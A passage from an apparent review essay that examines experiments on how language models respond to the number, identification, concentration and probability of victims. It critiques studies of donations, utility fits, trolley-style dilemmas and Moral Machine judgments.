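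The gap between the two extremes is large, at about one standard deviation. But the logarithm of the number of victims explained only 6 percent of the variance in gifts (the raw number explained 2 percent), so knowing the number of victims helps little in predicting any single gift. The share explained by the logarithm varied widely by model, with 33 percent for Llama 3 70B and zero for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Granite's result may be a ceiling effect, because in Raiyan's baseline experiment it gave an average of $4.90 or more whoever the victims were.

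The single child in this experiment also had a name and an age ("Amara, aged 6"), while the larger groups were anonymous. People often give more to a named victim than to anonymous ones, so some of the 91-cent fall from 1 child to 10 could come from dropping the name and age rather than from the larger number. Comparing one unnamed child with ten unnamed children would separate the two effects.

### When a smaller gift is not a mistake

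Raiyan assumes that a rational agent would give more as the number of victims rises, ideally in a straight line. That assumption is doubtful for a gift of $5. If the money buys ten meals, it buys ten whether one child is hungry or 3 million are. A donor who gives $3 in both cases hasn't overlooked anything about what the gift achieves.

The number in need could still affect what a small gift is worth. A larger crisis may include needier children, who would benefit more from the same meal, and that is a reason to give more. It may also attract more money from governments and other donors, which is a reason to give less. A few dollars might also complete the rescue of one child but have no noticeable effect on a famine. The prompt doesn't specify any of this, so even a line that falls as the number in need rises isn't necessarily an error.

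Giving less might be a mistake, though. In a 1997 paper, Jenni and Loewenstein found that people do more for identified victims mainly because a high proportion of those at risk can be saved. A $5 gift seems to solve the problem when one child needs help, but seems to make almost no difference when 3 million do. If the models gave less for that reason, they made the same mistake as the participants in the numbing experiments, because ten meals feed as many children in a large famine as in a small one.

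The three studies with numbers of victims test different things:

| Study | What grows | What the help achieves | If every victim counts equally, support should | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvousges and colleagues | Birds the nets would save | More as the number grows | Rise | Almost flat |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | People at risk | The same, and the question states it | Stay the same | Fell |
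| Raiyan | Children in need | The prompt doesn't specify | Depend on the model's assumptions | Fell |

Researchers could test a model more fairly by telling it how many children each dollar feeds, or by asking it how much a government should spend to end the whole crisis. That amount should clearly rise with the number of hungry children.

### A logarithmic value of lives

Asking a model to choose between two outcomes leaves less room for such assumptions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The main set, used on 23 models, had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, then converted the choices into a score for each outcome, called its utility.

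The conversion treats the utility of an outcome as slightly different each time the model considers it. It varies around a mean μ with a variance σ², following a bell curve. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x in Φ(1) = 84 percent of cases. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the model's actual choices.

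To study quantities, the researchers used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be a human life or a year of good health for a particular person. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0, and a is the model's sensitivity to quantity. Going from 1 life saved to 10 adds a × ln 10, or about 2.30a, to the utility. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 adds a × ln 1.01, or about 0.01a. The second change saves 10 more lives and the first saves 9, but the second adds less than half a percent as much utility. Adding another 2.30a would require going from 1,000 lives to 10,000.

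Taken literally, this curve implies severe numbing. Under it, saving 32 people for certain is worth about as much as a coin toss that saves either 1 person or 1,000 (about 500 on average), because ln 32 is about halfway between ln 1 and ln 1,000.

But choices between certain outcomes can't establish this. Mazeika and colleagues note that a ranking fits any set of utilities that keeps the same order, and N and ln N put the outcomes in the same order. The logarithmic shape comes from how consistently the model picks one outcome over another. A model could value every life equally and still choose less consistently when the numbers are close in relative terms, just as a person can misjudge which of two heavy suitcases weighs more. The researchers also found that larger models' utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the possible results. This suggests that the utilities carry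 more information than a ranking, but the gambles drew on a general set of outcomes. Researchers could find out whether a model would take the 32 certain rescues only by having it choose between gambles on numbers of lives.

With a = 1 and variances of 0.25 (invented values), the curve also predicts that the model will pick 10 lives over 1 more than 99.9 percent of the time, but 1,010 lives over 1,000 only 50.6 percent of the time. The second prediction is strange because a model given both numbers in one prompt can easily tell which is larger. If the model reliably picks 1,010, the logarithmic curve is a bad description of how it compares two amounts of the same good, although the curve is still a good summary of comparisons between different goods.

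### Exchange rates and what the fit assumes

With one curve for each good, the exchange rate between two goods follows from setting their utilities equal. Let L be lives saved and C be people cured of a painful but temporary illness. The model should be indifferent when

a_C ln N_C + b_C = a_L ln N_L + b_L

Solving for the number of cures gives

N_C = N_L^(a_L/a_C) × e^((b_L − b_C)/a_C)

If both goods have the same slope a, the power disappears and the exchange rate is constant at e^((b_L − b_C)/a). For example, if a = 1 and b_L − b_C = 2.30, one life is worth 10 cures and 100 lives are worth 1,000 cures.

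When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of people. Suppose a_L is 1.5 and everything else stays the same. One life is still worth 10 cures, but 100 lives are now worth 10,000 cures, or 100 cures each. A published rate can therefore be interpreted only if the slopes match or the paper states the quantity it applies to.

The exchange rate is also very sensitive to small differences in b when a model responds weakly to numbers, because the formula divides the gap in b by the slope before taking the exponential. If two goods have the same slope and their values of b differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is e^0.5, or about 1.6 to one, when the slope is 1. When the slope is 0.2, it is e^2.5, or about 12 to one. Both models prefer one unit of the better good to one unit of the other by the same amount, yet the second seems to value it far more. The large exchange rates that Mazeika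 and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, such as those between lives in different countries, could therefore come from a modest preference combined with a weak response to numbers. A low slope also magnifies small errors in b.

The researchers removed any good whose utilities strayed too far from the logarithmic curve. That makes sense for calculating a rate, but it also ensured that the remaining goods would fit the curve fairly well. The model also couldn't rate two options as equally good. Averaging over the two orders of the options should make a model that always answers "A" appear indifferent, but it can also create a false ranking, as in Wasson and colleagues' study.

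The wording is also a problem because models have to choose between "implied" states of the world. News that 1,000 people survived a disease also implies that at least 1,000 people had it, so choosing the smaller number could reflect a reasonable preference for a world without the disease. Researchers could avoid this by asking what the model would do when the same people are in danger under both options.

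GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across seven languages and across changes in punctuation, question wording and option labels, which supports the study's broad ranking of outcomes. This is weaker support for the exchange rates, because the correlation can be high over a wide range of outcomes even if the relative utilities of closely matched ones change. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and there is no reason to assume that its slopes and exchange rates apply to current models.

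### Lives saved against lives sacrificed

In many dilemmas, saving some people means killing others. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used nine such dilemmas to test six models that accept both text and pictures. They set the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed at seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1. They kept the characters' traits neutral or hidden and wrote eight variants of each dilemma, varying whether the harm was direct, whether it was intended and whether the decision-maker gained from it.

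In text, most of the models followed an S-shaped curve. They rarely acted when acting would cost more lives than it saved, and they acted much more often as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B acted in about 10 percent of cases at 1:10 and 60 percent at 10:1. The logistic curve from the previous section passes through these two points if the model's inclination to act is

x = 1.3 × log₁₀(lives saved / lives sacrificed) − 0.9

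This rough estimate from two values separates the model's sensitivity to numbers (1.3) from its reluctance to sacrifice anyone at all (0.9), which are easy to confuse. Together, the values imply that the model acts half the time when it can save about five people for each one it sacrifices.

Llama 3.2 90B largely stopped responding to the number of people harmed when the researchers drew each dilemma as a scene from a simple video game, with the description written into the image. It acted in 30 to 35 percent of cases at every ratio between the two groups, close to the 29 percent that its text curve gives when the groups are equal. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an open research model, changed even more, acting in about 10 percent of cases in text and nearly 100 percent with pictures, regardless of how many people died. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent.

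The models could read the images, since their transcriptions of the text were more than 95 percent similar to the original. Extra detail in the pictures doesn't explain the result either, because the models' answers stayed close to those for plain text when they described each picture in words and then decided from their own description. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the answers alone can't confirm that. The models may just be worse at using numbers in a picture. In a further experiment on the trolley problem, the researchers varied the number of people along with race, gender and profession, and estimated how much each influenced the decisions. For the smaller Qwen model, the influence of the numbers fell from about 22 percent with descriptions to under 5 percent with pictures. This matters for robots and vehicles, which will often rely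 on a camera to learn how many people are in danger.

*CORDA* tested ten models on four dilemmas that each trade one life for five, and the models' choices varied widely between them. All ten models pulled a lever to divert the trolley in more than 90 percent of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half the runs. The models sacrificed the one person even less often when that meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs. The models were small and medium-sized, with 4 to 26 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

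The four dilemmas all use the same numbers, so they can't show whether numbers stop mattering once the harm is direct. If pushing someone raised the reluctance in the formula for Llama 3.2 90B from 0.9 to 3 but left the sensitivity to numbers at 1.3, the model would act in only 11 percent of cases at five lives to one, and in 50 percent at about 200 to one. A model with an absolute rule against pushing people would also refuse at five to one, but it would still refuse at 200 or 2 million. To tell these models apart, a researcher would have to vary the number of people on the track below the footbridge, for example by testing 5, 50 and 500.

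Results from the full set of 90 dilemmas suggest that models follow prohibitions more reliably than rules about quantities. Given an explicit list of priorities, they followed rules such as avoiding direct harm to humans more reliably than rules about minimizing the number of humans harmed. The quantitative rule also produced most of the differences between models. However, the study counted refusals as inaction, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19 percent of all prompts, so some of its apparent insensitivity to numbers may be due to refusals.

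Earlier work also found little response to consequences, although it didn't vary the number of people. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on conflicts such as whether to tell a woman that her husband is cheating on her. It added a bad outcome to the action the model had chosen and a good outcome to the alternative. GPT-4o switched to the alternative in only 5.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 31.9 percent for a small Qwen model. Yuan and colleagues interpret the larger models' stability as adherence to moral rules. But the obvious consequences may already have influenced these models' first choices, so spelling them out added little.

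### Larger models and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 language model configurations on the same kind of dilemma. Some configurations were the same model with and without extended reasoning. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters. Most configurations answered 10,000 scenarios, and those with extended reasoning answered 5,000.

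The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, species, whether pedestrians were crossing legally and which group was larger. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability that a model would spare a group. If a model spares larger groups 70 percent of the time and smaller ones 30 percent, for example, the effect of number is 0.40. Takemoto then combined the nine effects into a single distance from human preferences:

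D = √( (m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)² )

where each m is the model's effect for one factor and each h is the human effect. Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and models with extended reasoning were about 16 percent closer than their size predicted.

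This is weak evidence about numbers of victims, because D combines all nine factors. For example, a small model might differ from people by 0.6 on species and 0.3 on number, and match them on everything else, which gives a distance of 0.67. A larger model that matched people on species too, but still differed by 0.3 on number, would have a distance of 0.30. It would be more than twice as close to people overall, but would respond to the number of lives in the same way as the small model. D also ignores the direction of a difference, so a model that gives more weight to numbers than people do counts as worse, even though people may give them too little weight.

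Takemoto reused a procedure from earlier Moral Machine tests of language models, so a preference for "Case 1" may have looked like concern for the larger group, as it could in the scenarios that Oh and Demberg checked. If that preference weakens as models grow, it could also contribute to the trend with model size.

### Why choices follow numbers more closely than gifts or ratings

In text-based choices, most models moved toward the option that saves more lives, but in Raiyan's experiment, gifts moved the other way. Part of the reason is that a choice shows the model both numbers, as Hsee's joint evaluation does. The old GPT-3.5 test fits this explanation, since the model's answers grew with the size of the problem only when it had seen its earlier answers.

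A choice also makes clear what each option achieves, whereas the effect of a $5 gift is unclear, and it doesn't require the model to convert lives into another unit. If $5 is the right gift for 3 million children, a proportional gift for one child would be less than a thousandth of a cent. The smallest gift above zero is a dollar, so no model could respond in proportion. Even a logarithmic response using the whole range from $0 to $5 would rise by only 77 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. Rating scales have the same problem, and there is little direct evidence on how models' ratings of wrongness change with the number of victims.

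Models' familiarity with the trolley problem may also matter. The internet has many discussions of it, and most include the argument that five lives outweigh one. Models could have learned to answer this kind of question without learning to weigh numbers in general, which might help explain why the response weakened so much when the dilemmas were shown as pictures.

The studies compared here used different models, stories and ranges. The choices between lives went no further than ten to one, while the gifts covered from one child to 3 million. People are also better at telling small numbers apart. A direct test would use the same models and the same harms for gifts, ratings and choices, and would include choices between large groups, such as 100,000 people and 3 million.

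## Harm concentrated on one person or spread over many

In the victim-count experiment, models gave the most when one hungry child needed help, but that child was also the only one with a name. Cases like this mix up three features of a harm. Concentration is how a fixed total of harm is divided among people. Singularity is whether there is one victim or several. Identification is whether the victim is a particular person, usually someone with a name, an age or a photograph.

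| Feature | One version | Other version | Total harm | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | One household loses $10,000 | 10,000 households lose $1 each | The same | None known |
| Singularity | One child has a fatal illness | Eight children have it | Eight times as large | One experiment by Raiyan |
| Identification | A sick child | Rokia, a sick seven-year-old from Mali | The same | Two experiments by Raiyan, and several more that also change the number of victims |

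Most of the evidence on models therefore concerns whether the victim is identified. Jones's concept of moral intensity includes how concentrated a harm is, but not whether its victim is identified. A model's judgments could change greatly when a child is named and still not depend at all on how a loss is divided.

### What people do

Most later work copies an experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people at an American university $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, while others had statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics, a difference known as the identifiable victim effect.

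The two letters also differ in other ways, so the gap could come from the photograph, the girl's age or the number of people in need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already removed these details. In an experiment with 76 students, some participants lost $10 in a lottery and others could share their own $10 with one of the losers. Donors gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the loser's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. They never learned who the person was. In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh gave an average of $2.93 toward a house if a charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 if it had yet to choose. Both differences are only just statistically significant, but they suggest that people can give more when the recipient has already been chosen, even if they know nothing about that recipient.

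Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims raises donations for a group as well as for one person. They asked 247 Israeli students what they would give to save either one sick child or eight, with four levels of detail about the children. The average for one child rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with an age, name and photograph, while the average for eight stayed at about 44. When 78 other students could give real money, they gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children.

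In this story the drug costs about $300,000 whether it saves one child or eight, and the money saves either everyone or no one. A shekel given to the group does eight times as much good, so giving less to the group is hard to defend. A preference for helping a large proportion of those in need can't explain the smaller gift, because the proportion is the same in both versions.

Later studies found much smaller effects or none. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of r = 0.05 between identification and helping. Converted to Cohen's d, that is

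d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.10

Gifts in the Save the Children experiment typically differed from their average by roughly $2, so a d of 0.10 would be a gap of about 20 cents, compared with the original gap of $1.66. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power found almost no effect. It also describes a reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, who found signs that journals had favored positive results and put the average correlation at 0.002.

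Maier and colleagues also failed to replicate the Save the Children result. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in an online atlas of replications. Majumder and colleagues then repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans, compared with 112 students in the original. Identifying the victim made no difference, nor did presenting one victim instead of a group, nor did combining the two. These participants were online and imagined giving away $5, so the result may not apply to someone holding a photograph and real money. Still, the best current estimate for people is an effect close to zero. A model that gives no more for a named child than for millions of anonymous ones may be closer to the typical person than a model that gives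 an extra dollar for the named child.

### One named child or millions of anonymous ones

Raiyan's basic experiment adapted the descriptions from the Save the Children study, without the photograph. Across 3,726 answers, the models gave an average of $4.06 for a named child and $3.79 for the millions, a pooled d of 0.223. Raiyan points out that this is about twice the average effect in people. The gaps in dollars are closer, at 27 cents for the models and perhaps 20 cents for people. Much of the difference in d arises because d divides the gap by the variation in answers, and the models' answers vary less.

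Combining the models also hides very different behavior. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller post-trained Llama 3, gave the full $5 every time, so they had no room to favor anyone. Without them, the pooled d rises to 0.265. Among the others, some strongly favored the named child and some favored the millions. The amount of randomness in a model's choice of words (its temperature) had a large influence:

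| Model | d, main results | d, almost no randomness | d, more randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The results at the two ends of the range are the least secure. Kimi K2.5 has only 35 answers in the breakdown by temperature. At the higher temperature it always gave $5 for the child and $3 for the millions, so an effect size that divides by the variation in answers can't be calculated. GPT-5.2 favored the named child at one temperature and the millions at the other. These results don't justify describing either model as having a fixed attitude to identified victims. Llama and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the named child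 at both temperatures, which is better evidence of a consistent preference.

The pooled figure is also uncertain. When the answers are split by temperature, d is 0.243 at the setting with almost no randomness and 0.096 at the more random one. The average gifts to the named child in that breakdown are $3.62 and $3.52. Both are well below the $4.06 in the main results, so the two analyses apparently cover different sets of answers.

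Raiyan suggests that reasoning-specialized models reverse the effect because their training favors utilitarian thinking. DeepSeek R1 fits this explanation, but gpt-oss-120b also reasons before it answers and has one of the largest positive effects in the main results.

If the two descriptions get different responses, identification may not be the cause, because the number of children changes too, from one to millions. The descriptions also differ in what they say a donation would do. The text about Rokia, one of the named children, says her life "will be changed for the better" by the gift and lists food, education and medical care. The text about the millions gives only figures on hunger, drought and displacement, so a donor who cares only about results could reasonably prefer the request for Rokia.

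The models may also recognize the experiment. The original study is famous, its wording has circulated for years, and some of these prompts described the model as a participant in a behavioral economics study. A model could give more for Rokia because it has learned that participants in the original study did.

### One child or eight, with more or less detail

A further experiment with 8,275 answers followed Kogut and Ritov's design, so it can separate identification from number. Every version describes children at a medical center who may die without treatment. The average gifts were:

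| | No details | Full description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.59 | $0.26 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.59 | $0.46 |

Details about the children raised the models' gifts to the group of eight more than their gifts to the single child, whereas Kogut and Ritov found that details raised gifts only for the single child. The models gave slightly more to one child than to eight, but only when the children were anonymous. With full descriptions, the average gifts differed by less than half a cent.

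Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect" and interprets it as the models responding to the story rather than the numbers. Whether it is a mistake depends on the cost of treatment, which the prompt doesn't give. If treating all eight children costs the same as treating one, as it did for Kogut and Ritov's students, the models ought to have given the group more. If the cost is instead the same for each child, $3.59 buys the same amount of care in both cases, and equal gifts make sense.

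The full descriptions add more than identifying details. Rokia's mentions her braids, her little brother and the village well, but it also gives her weight as 28 pounds, "far below what is healthy". The version with no details mentions severe malnutrition but no weight. Some of the 26 cents could therefore reflect sensitivity to the magnitude of the harm, because the full description conveys more vividly how ill she is.

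Another experiment, with 6,148 answers, added details to the description of a single child one step at a time. Adding an age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest change at any step. Adding gender, a name and a home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full life story raised it again to $3.62. The name did not increase gifts in this experiment, as it should have if identification worked by making the child a definite person.

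Raiyan proposes that a few bare facts make the child seem like an entry in a database, and calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue". The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The initial jump may not be due to identification, because an age of seven also signals vulnerability. The paper describes the version before the age was added as "a person in need" in one place and "a child" in another. If the prompt said "a person", adding the age also turned a possible adult into a child.

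In the one-or-eight experiment, the models also rated their own distress and empathy. The distress ratings statistically accounted for about 27 percent of the effect of the details on gifts, and the empathy ratings for about 6 percent. Raiyan compares this to Kogut and Ritov's finding that people's gifts rose with distress but not with empathic concern. However, the prompt asked for the donation before the ratings, so a model that had just given $5 might have reported high distress to match the gift. Raiyan acknowledges that it is unknown whether such ratings reflect anything inside the model.

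### Comparing victims and warning about the bias

People often become less generous to an identified victim when they think analytically. Small and colleagues briefly taught people that they react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap between gifts for one identified girl and gifts for millions of people described by statistics, mainly because gifts for the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36. Gifts for the millions barely changed, at $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it.

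Models given the same lesson gave the named child as much as before but gave the millions 18 cents less, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan describes this as closely replicating the human result. Total giving did fall in both cases, but people had given less to the girl, not to the millions. A summary table in the same paper lists the lesson as reducing the effect, which contradicts these figures. The models nearly always recognized the identifiable victim effect when asked afterward, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the result.

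The prompt may have caused this. It included an instruction to answer "as a person would", and the lesson then described people as reacting weakly to statistics. A model that followed both would give less to the millions. Nothing in the lesson states that the difference is wrong.

Another version of the lesson called the preference irrational and told the model to be consistent and put resources where they do the most good. Most of the gap remained. The effect was 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for two versions that only described the research, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

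Showing people both kinds of victim together also tends to reduce the effect. When Small and colleagues added the statistics to the girl's description, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found that people gave more to a single identified child than to an identified group when they saw only the child or only the group, but similar amounts when they saw both.

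The models still favored the child when they saw both causes together. Given $5 to divide, they put an average of $2.47 toward Rokia, almost twice the $1.28 they put toward a general fund for the food crisis, and kept most of the rest. Raiyan lists joint evaluation, in which both causes are presented together, as a remedy that halves the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. But the 0.07 comes from comparing prompts about the child alone with prompts containing both causes, so it doesn't compare the child with the millions, as the $5 split does.

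Mood had a clearer influence. Before the donation question, some models solved five arithmetic problems and others gave one-word emotional reactions to words such as "baby" and "home". Gifts for the named child averaged $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the emotional task, while gifts for the millions hardly differed. Small and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Neither experiment included a neutral task, so it isn't clear whether arithmetic lowers gifts for an identified victim, emotional words raise them, or both.

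### Post-training and the two Llama models

Raiyan argues that post-training amplifies the effect because human raters reward warm, sympathetic answers. The main evidence is that the effect was 0.47 in the base version of Llama 3 70B, which has had only pre-training, and 1.38 in the version that Meta trained to follow instructions.

In dollars, the two versions are almost the same:

| Llama 3 70B | Named child | Millions | Gap | d | Implied spread (gap ÷ d) |
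|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 | $1.83 |
| Post-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 | $0.72 |

The effect size d nearly tripled while the gap grew by only 15 percent, mainly because the post-trained model's answers varied less. Post-training also made the model more generous to everyone. The post-trained model gave the maximum for the named child every time, so its gap might have been larger with a budget of $10. But these figures are better evidence that post-training makes answers more uniform than that it makes a model favor identified victims.

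The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A base model continues text and hasn't learned to answer questions, so its number may be a prediction of what comes next in a document that looks like a survey. It also breaks the required answer format more often, and the analysis drops answers that the program can't read, so the remaining answers may not be typical. The breakdown by temperature includes this base model only at the more random setting, where it has 80 answers and the post-trained model has 100. The gaps at that setting are $0.75 and $0.80.

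Even a clean difference between the two versions wouldn't show which part of post-training caused it, and Raiyan accepts that several differences in training could contribute. The smaller Llama pair doesn't help, because its post-trained version always gave $5 and its base version produced too few usable answers. A better experiment would save a copy of a model after each stage of post-training and ask each copy the same questions, with a budget large enough that the answers don't reach the maximum.

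### Written reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning might be expected to work like analytic thinking in people and shrink the preference for the named child. In an experiment with 8,238 answers, Raiyan compared no reasoning instruction with three kinds:

| What the model had to think about first | Named child | Millions | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
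| The situation and the donation's impact (standard) | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| How the victims feel (empathetic) | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare (utilitarian) | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Standard reasoning more than doubled the gap. Utilitarian reasoning removed it, mostly by raising gifts for the millions by 40 cents. This is a better outcome than the lesson produced in people, who became consistent by giving less. But the instruction nearly specified the answer, so the result shows that a model can follow a utilitarian rule when asked, and little about what it would do unprompted.

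Raiyan explains the result for standard reasoning as "emotional scaffolding". A language model writes each sentence in light of the ones before it, so a sympathetic remark about Rokia could lead to a more sympathetic one, and eventually to a larger gift. This is plausible but untested, because the study didn't analyze the models' written reasoning. The results with the empathetic instruction also count somewhat against it. If growing sympathy widened the gap, an instruction to dwell on suffering should have widened it most. But the gap was smaller than with standard reasoning, because gifts for the millions rose as well.

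The instruction's wording could also explain why the model gave more after reading about the named child, without any build-up of sympathy, and this fits the results at least as well. Raiyan's standard instruction was more specific than "think step by step". It asked the model to consider what its gift would achieve, how many people it might help and the best way to spend money on charity. Only the text about the named child describes what a donation achieves, so following the instruction could lead the model to give more in that case.

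It is also unclear how much the models reasoned before choosing. The prompt told them to think before answering, but it also required an exact format, with the donation on the first line and the explanation on the last. A model without a separate thinking mode that followed this format strictly would have given its amount before writing any reasons. In that case, the instruction may have worked simply by mentioning impact.

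Researchers could test these explanations by adding the same sentence to both descriptions, such as "$1 buys two meals", and by putting the reasoning before the amount. If emotional momentum is the cause, the gap should remain after the sentence is added and grow with the amount of emotional language in the reasoning. Researchers should also report the gap in dollars. With standard reasoning, Llama 3 70B had an effect of 6.37, which was so large mainly because the model gave $5 for the named child nearly every time.

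### The same total, spread differently

No published experiment appears to give a language model a fixed total of harm and vary only how many people share it. The dilemmas in *CORDA*, for example, change how many die and by what means. The closest human evidence concerns a different kind of concentration, the proportion of a group that is harmed. Small and Loewenstein describe a disease that kills 100 people in a group of 100 as a calamity, and one that kills 100 people across a country as much less disturbing. Each victim suffers the same harm in both cases, but members of the smaller group faced a higher risk beforehand. A person who shows this effect of proportion, which Jenni and Loewenstein found, might still be indifferent between one loss of $10,000 and 10,000 losses of $1.

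Two studies of how models divide benefits are somewhat closer to this question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked people and models to allocate goods. In one problem, people chose the most equal division more often than any other, at 32.6 percent, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Models generally favored economic efficiency, and they still ignored the most equal division when the researchers made the alternatives much more unequal. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 models repeatedly distribute resources among smaller language models of differing ability. Most accepted severe inequality in exchange for a higher return. Limiting the length of their answers strengthened this tendency, while threats and temptations made their allocations fairer.

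In both studies, a more equal division could mean a smaller total. A model that picks the larger total may give no weight to how benefits are spread, or too little to outweigh the extra output. Neither study shows what a model would do if the totals were equal. Models might also treat losses differently from gains.

Fixing the total takes some care even in a simple case. Losing $10,000 usually hurts one household more than losing $1 hurts 10,000 households put together, because the last dollars a family has are worth more to it than the first ones it gives up. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth and every household has $50,000. The total loss of well-being is then

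one household: ln(50,000 / 40,000) ≈ 0.223

10,000 households: 10,000 × ln(50,000 / 49,999) ≈ 0.200

The concentrated loss is about 12 percent worse than the spread-out loss, or about 65 percent worse if every household has only $15,000. A model that rates the concentrated loss as somewhat worse may therefore be measuring total harm correctly, without giving extra weight to concentration.

A weak response to numbers could produce the same preference. Imagine that a model's judgment of badness depends on the number of victims n and the loss to each victim s as

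badness = n^α × s^β

where α is its sensitivity to number and β is its sensitivity to severity. If the total T = n × s is fixed, then s = T/n and the formula becomes

badness = T^β × n^(α − β)

Suppose a model's judgment of badness scales with the number of victims to the power α and the size of each loss to the power β. Spreading a fixed total loss over more people then makes no difference if α and β are equal. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, spreading the loss from one household to 10,000 multiplies the judged badness by 10,000^(−0.2), reducing it to about 16 percent of the original. This drop occurs only because the model is less responsive to the number of victims than to the size of each loss, but it could look like a strong aversion to concentrated harm. Researchers therefore need to vary number and severity separately before changing how a total is spread.

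*Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross that compares one early death, 5 million moderate headaches, and 5 million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death. Norcross argues that most people consider the risks worse than the single death, since five people would be expected to die. He also argues that the headaches are worse than the risks, since people with headaches accept a similar risk when they drive to buy medicine. Together these claims imply that enough headaches are worse than a death, which many people reject. *Quantifying Harm* replies that people weigh the same risk differently in the two comparisons, treating it as practically zero when they think about driving but giving it too much weight when they compare it with a certain death.

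Presenting the three comparisons to a model in separate conversations could show whether its choices are circular, but the puzzle changes severity, probability and spread at once. A cleaner test would use the leaking valve again and have the model choose which is worse, one household losing $10,000 or some number of equally wealthy households losing $1 each. A model that counts only dollars should switch to judging the spread-out loss worse at 10,000 households. One that also allows for each dollar mattering more to a household with less money should switch at around 11,200 if each household has $50,000. If a model doesn't switch until a million, either it gives extra weight to concentrated losses or it responds weakly to large numbers, and the separate measurements of α and β would help to tell which.

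## The probability of harm

The households in that example are certain to lose money, but many harms that people ask models about may never happen. By the expected-harm standard, halving the chance of a harm halves how much it is worth giving up to prevent it. A manager who would give up four days of production to remove a 2 percent chance that the valve fails should give up two days to remove a 1 percent chance, as long as each lost day costs the same.

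### How people weigh probabilities

People's choices often don't follow this rule. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces each probability with a decision weight. As *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) summarizes it, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate to high ones too little. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, use a standard formula for the weight:

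w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

If φ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for people facing losses of money was 0.69. Applied to a valve that could make 1,000 people ill, it gives these figures:

| Chance of failure | Expected illnesses | Decision weight | Certain illnesses with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
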